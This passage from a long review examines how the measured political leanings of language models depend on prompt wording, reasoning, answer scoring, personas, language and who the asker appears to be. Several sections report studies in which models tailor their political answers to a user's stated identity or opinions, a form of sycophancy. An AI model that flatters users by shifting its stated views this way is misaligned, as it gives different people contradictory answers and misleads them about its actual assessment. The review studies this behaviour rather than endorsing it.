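When asked to play an authoritarian left-winger, the models gave left-wing economic answers, but in seven of the eight, no more than half of the social answers were authoritarian. One model rejected "an eye for an eye" on the grounds that socialists should address the social causes of crime. The models may have too few examples of authoritarian socialism to draw on, or safety training may interfere. The PCT's idea of authoritarianism, which includes harsh punishment and traditional morals, may also fit the right better than the left.

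### Writing first, then choosing

Debevc and colleagues also ran an English-only version in which the model wrote a reply to the proposition before choosing an option. They then added a short ending such as "Final answer key:" and read the label probabilities there. They ran Qwen both with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before replying.

| Comparison | Economic change | Social change |
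|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reply, compared with direct choice | −0.65 | −0.72 |
| Reply after reasoning, compared with direct choice | −1.91 | −1.54 |
| Qwen with reasoning, compared with Qwen without | −0.33 | −0.20 |

All the average changes were to the left and in the libertarian direction. The comparisons with direct choice use only 12 matching prompts per model, and the effect of an ordinary reply could be zero after accounting for differences between models. The Qwen comparison has many more matching prompts, and its economic shift is well supported. Its social shift isn't, because the 8-billion-parameter model moved the other way.

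Qwen's scores also varied less with reasoning, and the area they covered on the chart shrank by about half. But the centre of that area moved, so the steadier scores aren't just a more precise measurement of the same position. The runs with and without reasoning also used different temperatures and length limits, which may explain some of the difference.

The economic shift is in the opposite direction from the one Röttger and colleagues saw when GPT-3.5 and Mistral wrote opinion pieces. Writing changed the result in both experiments, but an evaluator could not have predicted the direction of one shift from the other.

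When the model's written answer and final label were both clear, they agreed 95% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time for the smallest Gemma. In some older chat models, the first letter and the written answer agreed much less often. The higher agreement here makes sense because the model chose its label after writing.

### Refusals that the scoring can't see

The main experiment can't register a refusal because it rescales the label probabilities. Explicit refusals were rare in the written replies, so this may not have distorted the results much for these models in English.

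Label scoring could matter more in other studies. Gurgurov and colleagues had seven open models write their choices on the PCT in 14 languages. Qwen 3 nearly always gave a usable answer, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 failed to on 0.5% of items in English and 29.3% in Russian. The larger Aya Expanse model failed on 0.7% in English and 24.8% in Persian. Label scoring would have turned these missing answers into political positions, so some of the measured differences between languages would have come from answers the models had not given.

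The eight models Debevc and colleagues tested are all open, come from two companies and have at most 32 billion parameters. The larger models had a more consistent lean, but four sizes per family are too few to extrapolate to leading commercial models, which are much more capable. Many of those commercial models also don't expose the probabilities this method needs.

### Two smaller designs

Two studies from 2025 covered fewer variations but tested things that this one left out.

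| | Debevc and colleagues | Kamal and colleagues | Faulborn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Variations per model | 300 for each persona and precision | 80 | 30 |
| Answers | Label probabilities | Generated choices | Mostly free text |
| Main additional test | Language and option order | Further training | Politically reversed statements |

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, combined the ten prompt openings from Röttger and colleagues with two values each of three decoding settings, including temperature, which gave 80 combinations, few enough to run them all. They used analysis of variance, which checks whether average scores differ between groups by more than the variation within the groups would explain. The prompt opening significantly changed the economic scores of all four models but the social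 scores of only one. Temperature had no significant effect.

This is compatible with what Debevc and colleagues found. In the two-prompt example above, the average score is zero at every temperature, so comparing averages would show no effect of temperature, even though greedy decoding makes the answer depend entirely on the prompt. There may also be a simpler explanation for two of the models, Falcon and Mistral. Their average scores on a second political quiz, 8 Values, were identical at both temperatures, which suggests that the temperature setting never took effect.

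Kamal and colleagues also trained the models further on eight datasets, four political and four on neutral subjects such as film reviews and mathematics problems. The neutral datasets changed the scores about as often as the political ones did. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points, more than most prompt changes did. Such summaries seem unlikely to contain that much economic ideology. The training may instead have changed how readily the model agrees or which option it tends to choose. Because the researchers did not vary the option order, either change would look like a shift in political opinion.

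Faulborn and colleagues took more care over the statements, using three versions of each and collecting 88,110 replies in all. Some versions take opposite political positions, so a model's habit of agreeing cancels out. Rotating the answer options can't correct for that habit, but it does cancel a preference for a particular letter or position. That preference mostly disappears when models answer in free text.

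One of the ten prompt openings asked for a rating from 1 to 5. In eight of the 11 models, this opening produced a score far from the average of the others, but the direction of the difference varied. Base models were especially unstable. The smallest Llama 2 base model scored as clearly right-wing with the prompt "Please respond to the provided statement" and moderately left-wing with "Give your opinion on the provided statement". The instruction-tuned models were steadier, apart from GPT-3.5.

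The choice of questionnaire also mattered. Faulborn and colleagues ranked the models separately by their answers to the PCT and to the World Values Survey. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones, where 1 would mean the same order. They give the example of GPT-3.5, which agreed with a PCT statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. A person could consistently hold both views, so this looks more like a difference in what the two questionnaires ask than a contradiction in the model.

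The free-text method also had missing data. A classifier sorted the replies into agreement, disagreement, neutral and unrelated, and the researchers discarded those it was less than 90% confident about, about a third of the total. The classifier was very accurate on the remaining replies. But hedged and ambiguous replies are probably the hardest to classify, so discarding the low-confidence ones may have made the models' opinions look firmer than they were.

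## How answers change with who seems to be asking

Debevc and colleagues varied six features of the prompt, but not the asker's identity. Chat models tend to adapt their replies to the user's views, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A common explanation is that the people who rank replies during feedback training prefer the ones that agree with them. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether sycophancy also affects opinion evaluations, where the asker is usually an anonymous researcher.

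### One added sentence

In April 2026, one study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It first gave each model the 62 items of the Political Compass Test, 25 items from the Pew Political Typology (a quiz that sorts Americans into political groups) and about 1,550 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Answers from Democratic and Republican respondents were available for 1,540 of the panel questions.

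They then repeated both quizzes, and the 500 panel questions on which the parties differ most, under six conditions. One had no introduction. In the other five, the question followed a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The question and its options stayed the same. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

To score the panel questions, Törnberg and Schimmel used the same Wasserstein distance as Santurkar and colleagues, but measured it separately to each party's answers. Each model gave one letter per question, which makes the calculation simple. If a share pₖ of Democrats chose option k out of N, and the model chose option a, the distance to Democrats is

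Σₖ pₖ |k − a| / (N − 1).

The model's distance from Democrats is the average number of steps between its answer and a Democrat's, as a fraction of the whole scale. Suppose a question asks how much tax the rich should pay, and Democrats split 50/30/15/5 over the four options and Republicans 10/20/30/40 (invented numbers).

| Model's answer | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
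| Much more | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Somewhat more | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The same | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Less | 0.75 | 0.33 |

A model that answers "somewhat more" is closer to Democrats, and one that answers "the same" is closer to Republicans, so a one-step change in the answer can change which party the model is closer to on an item.

With no stated asker, the six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of all 1,540 questions. On the 500 most partisan ones, the asker's identity made a large difference:

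| Stated asker | Items closer to Democrats, range across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed most. When the asker was a conservative, their answers were still closer to Democrats' on only 14 to 15% of items. On the PCT, five of the six models moved from the left half of the scale to the right half, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed in the left half. When the asker was a university researcher studying how models answer surveys, each model's share of items closer to Democrats stayed within 5 points of its original figure, so the models weren't just reacting to an extra sentence in the prompt.

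### Less room on the left

Törnberg and Schimmel emphasise that the effect is lopsided. By their count, the models' answers moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one.

That ratio is unstable because it divides by a number close to zero. The progressive asker brought the answers only 0.010 closer to Democrats in the original run, and the change disappeared when the researchers averaged four runs. Another of their analyses puts the ratio at about 13. The measure can also miss movement to the left. In the tax example, a model that goes from "somewhat more" to "much more" moves a full step, but its distance to Democrats is 0.25 both times.

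The shares of items don't have this problem, but they can't exceed 100%. Taking the middle of each range, the progressive asker raised the share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the distance to 100%. The conservative asker lowered it to 28.5%, which is 61% of the distance to zero. Relative to the room available, the models moved about equally far in both directions. This rough calculation suggests that most of the asymmetry in the shares comes from where the models started.

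Törnberg and Schimmel also think models are more likely to have less room to move towards the side they already favour than to resist conservative cues. The results of a study of Brazilian politics, *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, mostly fit this explanation. Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) told 21 models that the user was on the left or on the right, and most moved further for the right-wing user. Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model that started on the right, moved further for the left-wing user. But so did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started on the left, so the starting point can't explain every result. Soares and colleagues add that their right-wing statements may have been harder to endorse.

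### What the models thought the asker wanted

Törnberg and Schimmel's boldest suggestion is that when a prompt doesn't say who is asking, models answer as if the asker were a left-leaning researcher. They suggest that some of the models' familiar left lean comes from favoring answers that such a person would like.

To test this, the researchers asked the models which letter "the person asking this question wants to hear" on the 30 most partisan questions, and then asked for the models' own answers. The Democrat-coded option was the one whose popularity among Democrats most exceeded its popularity among Republicans. The models picked it as the answer the asker wanted 75% of the time when no asker was described, 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one.

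The 75% is striking, but a model's explanation of its answers can be wrong, as the researchers acknowledge. The question also assumes that the asker wants a particular answer. A model that rates the Democrat-coded option as correct might name it because it predicts that a researcher wants the correct answer. In that case, the model's own lean would be causing its guess about the asker, rather than the guess causing the lean.

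Another of their probes fits the argument poorly. When the models described the likely asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, usually because of the multiple-choice format. But the imagined asker's politics averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. It's hard to see why answers tailored to a moderate would lean well to the left.

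Telling the models that the asker is a university researcher doesn't settle the matter either. Törnberg and Schimmel would expect this to change the answers little, because in their view the models already answer as if a researcher were asking. But the answers would also change little if a description of the asker affected them only when it revealed the asker's politics.

### Looking for a neutral asker

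A more direct test replaces the imagined researcher with a different asker. If the left lean came mainly from trying to please an academic, it should shrink when the asker is plainly not an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel tried an "ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing civics homework and a retiree who got the survey in the mail. The table gives distances to Democrats on the 30 most partisan questions.

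| Model | No stated asker | Ordinary American | Retiree | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.258 | 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.173 | 0.675 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.272 | 0.261 | 0.189 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.296 | 0.282 | 0.188 | 0.645 |
| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.315 | 0.285 | 0.186 | 0.816 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.283 | 0.222 | 0.653 |
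| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.216 | 0.225 | 0.301 | 0.168 | 0.748 |

When the person asking seemed to be an ordinary American or a retiree, the models' answers moved on average about 0.03 away from Democrats, roughly 7% of the shift for a conservative. A student made almost no difference. GPT-5's answers moved more than the other models' for the ordinary American and the retiree, so imagining that a researcher is asking may affect its answers somewhat. Across the models as a group, the answers still leaned toward Democrats.

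Törnberg and Schimmel point out that none of these people is certain to be neutral. A model may associate retirees with conservative views and students with liberal ones. Not saying who is asking doesn't help, because the model can still guess from the format. They conclude that a neutral prompt is hard to specify, and they don't claim that the left lean would disappear with one.

Evidence from other models also counts against the idea that models lean left to please an academic. *Framing the Narrative* gave models 2,700 invented user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stated ideology had by far the largest effect. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. None of the other four attributes explained as much as 2% of the variation in any model's answers. Telling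 a model the user's education barely changes its answers, so a guess that the user is an academic probably doesn't change them much either.

### A cue or an instruction?

A model could interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as information about the asker or as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. If the model interpreted it as a request, the experiment would mostly have measured how well the model follows instructions.

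Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably plays some part, but argue that it doesn't explain everything. Their main evidence is the 75% figure, since the models expected the asker to want a Democrat-coded answer even when the prompt contained nothing like an instruction. But that is weak evidence of how the models understood the conservative sentence. Another of their conditions is more useful, because its sentence can't be mistaken for a request to play a role. When the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the answers also moved to the right, though by less.

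Longer conversations offer better evidence. In Timoneda's study, scripted users revealed their views on abortion over several turns of small talk, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. They never asked the model to answer from a particular side. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users, 4.82 for strongly conservative users, and 6.79 when the user had revealed nothing. The shifts were therefore 1.6 points for liberal users and 2.0 for conservative users, much closer to equal than eight to one.

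On contested topics, who seems to be asking can also affect whether a model takes a position at all. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. On the settled topics of climate change and Nazism, however, five of the six systems gave the same firm answer to every kind of user.

The users in Timoneda's study stated opinions, while those in Törnberg and Schimmel's only gave a label. Models can react very differently to opinions and labels. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items and scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Some prompts described the user's political group, some included a user's opinion, and some did both.

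| Model | Gap between right-wing and left-wing labels | Gap between right-wing and left-wing opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 4.6 | 10.3 |

Kimi followed the label and moved away from the stated opinion. Across all 13 models, those that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. However, the prompt's wording made labels more likely to affect the answers, because it requested "an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which comes close to requesting a tailored reply. Even so, an evaluator who tests only one kind of cue can mistake a very suggestible model for a steady one.

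### Six models and a correlation of 0.80

Törnberg and Schimmel also rely heavily on the finding that models leaning furthest left with no stated asker moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of +0.80. They argue that a model committed to left-wing views should resist a conservative cue, so the pattern suggests accommodation.

Six models are too few to support this. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 among six points runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The calculation also favours a high result, because the size of the shift is the difference between where a model finished and where it started, and the starting position is then correlated with a number that contains it. Medical statisticians know the problem well. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, show that a change always correlates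 with its own baseline. In the standard illustration, which *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* repeats, two unrelated variables produce a correlation of about 0.71 in size. More generally, if the starting positions have a standard deviation of s₁ and the final positions are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of s₂, the expected size is

s₁ / √(s₁² + s₂²).

The distances in the table of six models allow a partial check. On those 30 questions, closeness to Democrats at the start correlates with the size of the shift at 0.83, or 0.60 without GPT-5. But the shift is calculated partly from the starting position, so the formula would give 0.57 even if the starting and final positions were unrelated. Comparing the two positions directly avoids this overlap. The models that started closest to Democrats tended to finish furthest from them, but the correlation is 0.55, and chance alone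 would produce one at least that strong about a quarter of the time.

Even a solid correlation would not show whether the models were accommodating the user or obeying an instruction. If every model simply played a similar conservative on request, those that started further left would also move further. The claim that models resist conservative cues is wrong with or without a correlation, because all six moved a long way to the right.

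### Personas in the system prompt

A company can change a model's answers more openly by describing a character in the system prompt. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 such personas, ranging from moderate to extreme. They gave seven commercial models a 70-item political questionnaire ten times with each persona and ten times without one. The persona explained about 88% of the variation in the 63,700 responses on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis. Differences between the models' average positions explained less than 3%.

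These percentages depend on the study's design. The researchers chose personas from across the political range and told the models what to believe, so persona was likely to have a large effect. They mention another study that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording. In that study, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. The low percentage for choice of model here is more informative, because it would have been higher if a model had refused to play extreme characters, and none consistently refused.

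Their results also show whether personas move models equally in both directions. On a 100-point scale, the most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points, and its left-wing counterpart moved them 38. But because the models started on the left, the left-wing persona still brought them closer to its target, stopping 8 points short compared with 11. Reporting only the distance moved would make the models look easier to move right than left. On the social axis, by contrast, the authoritarian persona both moved the models further and brought them closer to its target than the libertarian one did.

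Fu and colleagues gave five of their models a political persona and found that this changed the models' starting positions but hardly affected how far a user could move them. The presence of a persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shifts.

### Steerable or inconsistent

A model is *steerable* if a cue moves its answers in a predictable direction, and *inconsistent* if its answers change when nothing relevant has changed. The two are easy to confuse in a single test. Suppose three askers each give two models ten rewordings of a question about a wealth tax. The table's cells count how often each model supports the tax (again with invented numbers).

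| | Progressive | No stated asker | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Model Q | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A hypothetical model P might give answers that depend entirely on who seems to be asking and stay the same however the question is worded. Another model, Q, might ignore the asker and answer at random. An evaluator who used one wording for each of three askers could get "yes, yes, no" from both models, and could not tell from those answers which one was responding to the asker.

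P. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their main conditions and found that the typical model chose the same answer letter every time it received the same prompt. Answers to the conservative asker varied most, but their standard deviation was only 0.034, compared with a shift of about 0.15. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) found similar consistency in an older model, GPT-3.5. The model's agreement with Germany's Christian Democrats was 54.7% on the paper's scale at first, and 63.4% after the user claimed to be their parliamentary leader, Friedrich Merz. Each figure varied by only 1 to 1.4 points over ten runs. The repeated runs tested only consistency under identical prompts, and neither experiment reworded the sentence identifying a given asker.

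*Framing the Narrative* also compared questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. On average, every model moved towards the side that uses the term, which suggests that it treated the wording as a clue to the asker's politics or to the expected answer. This makes the reversals hard to classify, because a test of paraphrase robustness would count them as inconsistency.

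Whether steerability is a fault depends on what the user asked for. Batzner and colleagues got similar shifts from "I am Friedrich Merz" and "You are Friedrich Merz", and they prefer to call both personalisation rather than sycophancy. They argue that sycophancy implies flattery, and that a test like theirs can't measure what a model intends or how users perceive its answers. Their label seems right for "You are", where the user has asked the model to play a role. Someone who mentions their politics and asks for the model's own view hasn't asked for that, and has no way of knowing that another user got the opposite answer. This situation may become more common as chatbots remember more about people. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views, even though the user never set out to steer it.

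## Swiss referendums: the same politics as principle and as decision

In the experiments on the asker, different people put the same political question to the models. Barmettler specified no asker and varied the kind of question instead. Models first filled in a policy questionnaire, then voted on proposals from Swiss referendums, in each of Switzerland's four national languages.

### The two instruments

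Smartvote is a Swiss website where candidates answer policy questions before an election, so that voters can answer the same questions and see who matches them. About 20% of voters use it, according to Smartvote. Barmettler put its 75 questions from the 2023 election to 72 models, kept 66 of the models, and compared them with 184 members of the lower house of parliament. A "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. (Eight questions about dividing up a budget don't fit this scale, so the analysis uses the other 67.) A model's agreement with a party is

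100 × (1 − mean of (a − b)² / 100²),

where a is the model's answer to a question and b is the average answer of the party's members.

The second instrument is a set of 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. Before each vote, citizens get an official booklet with a summary, some background and the arguments on both sides. Nine leading models received the summary alone, the summary with the background, or the whole text, and had to answer "yes" or "no". Agreement with a party is the share of votes on which the model's answer matched the party's official recommendation.

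| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 67 policy questions | 48 proposals |
| Models analysed | 66 | 8 |
| Permitted answers | Four | Two |
| Compared with | Members' own answers | Party recommendations |
| Arguments for and against | In every prompt | None in the main version |
| Language | German | German in the main version, plus three others |
| Missing answers | Scored as 50 | Left out |

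### From the left to the centre

The six parties that hold nearly all the seats are, from left to right, the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the FDP (the Liberals) and the Swiss People's Party. For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between a party's place in this order and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average across the eight models that took both tests was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums. Five of the eight models agreed most with the left on Smartvote and with the Centre on the referendums.

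The rank correlation of +0.34 is poor evidence of centrism by itself, because it can't show whether agreement peaks in the middle. A model that agreed most with the Centre, then with the FDP, the Green Liberals, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the People's Party, would get 0.03. The evidence for the move to the centre is in the party-by-party figures.

The correlation must have risen in all eight models, because the significance test gave p = 0.008, the lowest value it can give with eight models. Adding more models to this small sample would not make the finding much more reliable, since they would all vote on the same 48 proposals.

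The models were also less left-wing on Smartvote than −0.77 suggests, so they moved less than "from the left to the centre" implies. Barmettler mapped the members of parliament by their answers and placed the models on the same map, where the models' average position was nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre. In an earlier test, reported in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), ChatGPT answered the short version of the questionnaire, and seven of the 12 candidates whose answers were closest to its own were Green Liberals.

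Barmettler also reports that a model's position on Smartvote did not predict how far it sided with the left in the referendums (correlation −0.25). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant. The models' Smartvote positions also varied less on the left-right dimension than those of the members of four of the six parties, so there was little difference between models to base a prediction on.

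### Deciding, remembering or saying no

A model's training data may include the results of the referendums. GPT-5.4's answers matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 votes, and every prompt included the title and date of the vote. Barmettler considers memorisation a serious problem for that figure but not for the move to the centre, arguing that a memorised result doesn't determine which party a model's answers agree with.

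But a model that repeated the result of every vote would agree with each party as often as that party had been on the winning side. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009), in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, describe how the centre parties win most often in the Swiss parliament, because they decide which side gets a majority. If they also win most often in referendums, a model that repeats memorised results will look centrist.

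Barmettler tested whether the models had memorized referendum results by comparing their answers on votes held before and after each model's release. Command A matched the result in 80% of the earlier votes and 75% of the later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and 62.5%. There were only eight later votes for each model, and neither is the model that matched nearly everything. DeepSeek's answers are better evidence against memorization. They matched the popular result only about 70% of the time but the Centre party's recommendation 88% of the time, so the model can't just have been repeating results.

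Two other models mostly voted No. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral 40, or 94% and 83%. Barmettler sorted the proposals by whether a Yes was the progressive or the conservative answer:

| Model | Voted No when Yes was progressive (23 proposals) | Voted No when Yes was conservative (17 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% |

Barmettler calls this aversion to change. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less often, even if it hasn't moved to the right on any issue. But the experiment can't distinguish a dislike of change from a habit of answering "no", like the one Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because every prompt asked whether to accept the proposal, never whether to reject it. For Mistral, a habit seems more likely, because it voted Yes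 on 17% of the proposals in German and 38% in Italian, and a dislike of change shouldn't depend on the language of the booklet.

The other six models moved in the same direction without any significant leaning towards No, so the habit can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether the two instruments ought to agree

The move from four options to two is the most obvious difference between the tests. Barmettler argues that merging the four options into two can lower overall agreement but can't reverse its direction, then concedes in the limitations that scale effects and real shifts can't be fully separated. It is somewhat reassuring that the models agreed most with the left on Smartvote even though the scoring formula favours parties with divided or moderate members, which are mostly in the centre. A party whose members are evenly divided has an average near 50, so even a model at the far end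 of the scale gets about 75% agreement with it. A stronger check would be to repeat the Smartvote questions with only "yes" and "no" as options, since a model that picks "rather yes" might well answer "no" when given only those two.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote questions are about principles, while referendums are about specific bills with costs. That distinction does not always hold, since one Smartvote question is whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments from both sides, while the German summaries used for the main result did not. But adding arguments to the referendum prompts made little difference, as the models gave the same answer with all three amounts of information in 81 to 96% of votes.

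People tend to give the same answer in both settings. Schwarz and colleagues found 34 Smartvote questions that came up in parliament in identical or nearly identical form between 2003 and 2009, and compared what members had told voters with how they voted. They merged the four answer options into two so that the answers could be compared with votes. About 85% of the votes matched the earlier answers. The rate was around 90% for Social Democrats and Greens and around 75% for the two centre parties. When a member's answer had differed from the majority of their party group, they voted with the group about two-thirds of the time.

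By that standard, a respondent who sided with the left on Smartvote should mostly side with it again in a vote. But Schwarz and colleagues compared answers to the same question, while Barmettler compared overall profiles on two different sets of issues. Barmettler's results therefore can't show that a model supported a policy on Smartvote and then voted against it. Matching Smartvote questions to referendums on the same subject would test this, and would also remove most of the doubt about whether the 48 proposals happened to suit the centre.

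Barmettler expects models to shift to the right on concrete trade-offs in any country. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary proposals, with the option to abstain on the Spanish ones. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the far right. Rewording the prompt changed some votes, especially in smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

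So using real proposals and a two-way choice is not enough to remove the left lean. The results may disagree because Chen and colleagues mostly tested small or older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The proposals may also contribute, since a parliamentary motion can ask the government to do something without setting out the cost, and the researchers kept only the clauses containing the request. A habit of answering "for" could matter too. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones do, a model with that habit will look left-wing, just as a model that always votes No looks less left-wing in Switzerland.

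### Models that did not answer

Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ninth model in the referendum experiment, out of the main analysis because it gave no usable answer to 98% of the German summaries. That rate fell to 13% with the full text and was 54% with the Romansh summaries. Grok, by contrast, failed to answer 50 to 73% of the longer French prompts but under 9% of the short ones.

Some of these may not have been refusals. The program searched each reply for a "yes" or "no" and counted any reply that was ambiguous or several paragraphs long as a refusal.

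On Smartvote, Barmettler excluded four models that left more than a quarter of the questions unanswered, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which left 83.6% unanswered. For the other models, Barmettler scored each missing answer as 50, which has the drawbacks discussed earlier. Under the agreement formula, a missing answer counts as at least 75% agreement with every party on that question, and more with a divided party. Replacing the 50 with other values did not change the finding that the models are to the left of parliament's average.

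### One proposal in four languages

For the language comparison, Barmettler used the government's own versions of the booklets. The table shows the share of proposals on which all of a model's usable answers agreed across the four languages, and how often the model voted Yes in each language.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
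|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

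Qwen and Grok have the same consistency score, but Qwen's is much stronger evidence of stable opinions. Grok nearly always votes No, so its answers would often match across languages by chance. If each model had voted at random in every language, at the rates in the table, all four answers would have matched about 12% of the time for Qwen and about 61% for Grok.

GPT-5.4's near-perfect score may also partly reflect memorised results. All four versions kept the title and date of the vote in German, so the model could have recognised the vote and given the same answer each time.

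After correction for the number of comparisons, only Llama and Mistral showed significant differences between languages. All of Llama's involved Italian, in which it accepted nearly everything. In Romansh, Mistral said Yes in 82% of its usable answers, but only about 28 of its 48 answers were usable. If the rest were all counted as No, the figure would be 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland often vote differently, but Barmettler found no sign that models had picked up this divide from their training text. The proposals on which models answered differently in French and German were not the ones that divided the two regions, although 48 votes would often be too few to reveal a modest relationship.

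### Translation errors

A model may answer differently in two languages because the two versions of the question don't mean the same thing. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from translated exams. A Slovenian version turned "without resolve" into "with decision", and a French one turned a male patient into a female one. Errors like these lead to wrong answers on an exam, but a lost "not" in a political questionnaire produces a valid answer that is scored for the wrong side. One reversed answer can move the economic score on the Political Compass Test by about a point, so two such errors could change the score more than most of the language effects in this literature.

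Problems can also come from the original wording. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes corrections to 22 English questions, 8.8% of a mathematics test, mostly because they were ambiguous. A translator often has to choose one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, and translators into different languages may choose different ones. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, report that machine translation translates some parties' texts worse than others, so its errors may not be politically neutral.

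### Separating language from wording

Levy Yeyati and colleagues designed their October 2026 study around this problem. They gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, four times each. The ranking reversals mentioned earlier come from this part of the study, and some of them mean little because two of the models were only 0.06 points apart on the English social axis.

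They then had the translation program DeepL make new Spanish and French versions from the English. If faulty official translations had caused the differences, new ones should have removed them. Finally, they reworded all three versions by having DeepL translate them into German and back. This varies the wording within each language, which shows how much of an apparent language effect could come from wording alone. The table gives the shifts on the economic axis, where positive numbers mean further right than in English.

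| Model | Spanish: official | Spanish: new translation | Spanish: reworded | French: official | French: new translation | French: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Large | −1.7 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

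The new translations mostly reproduced the results from the official ones. Across both axes, 13 shifts had been large enough not to depend on a few items, and 12 of them remained. The researchers had flagged ten Spanish items whose meaning differed from the English, but removing them did not reverse any of the well-supported shifts. Translation error is therefore unlikely to explain the main pattern on this test.

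Rewording changed the results more. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish vanished, and three models that had barely moved now appeared well to the left of their English positions. Much of this probably came from the English version, where rewording moved four of the models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, making any other language look more left-wing by comparison. The French results in the table shifted the same way. An evaluator who saw only the reworded test might conclude that Spanish makes models more left-wing, even though the change was largely in the English results.

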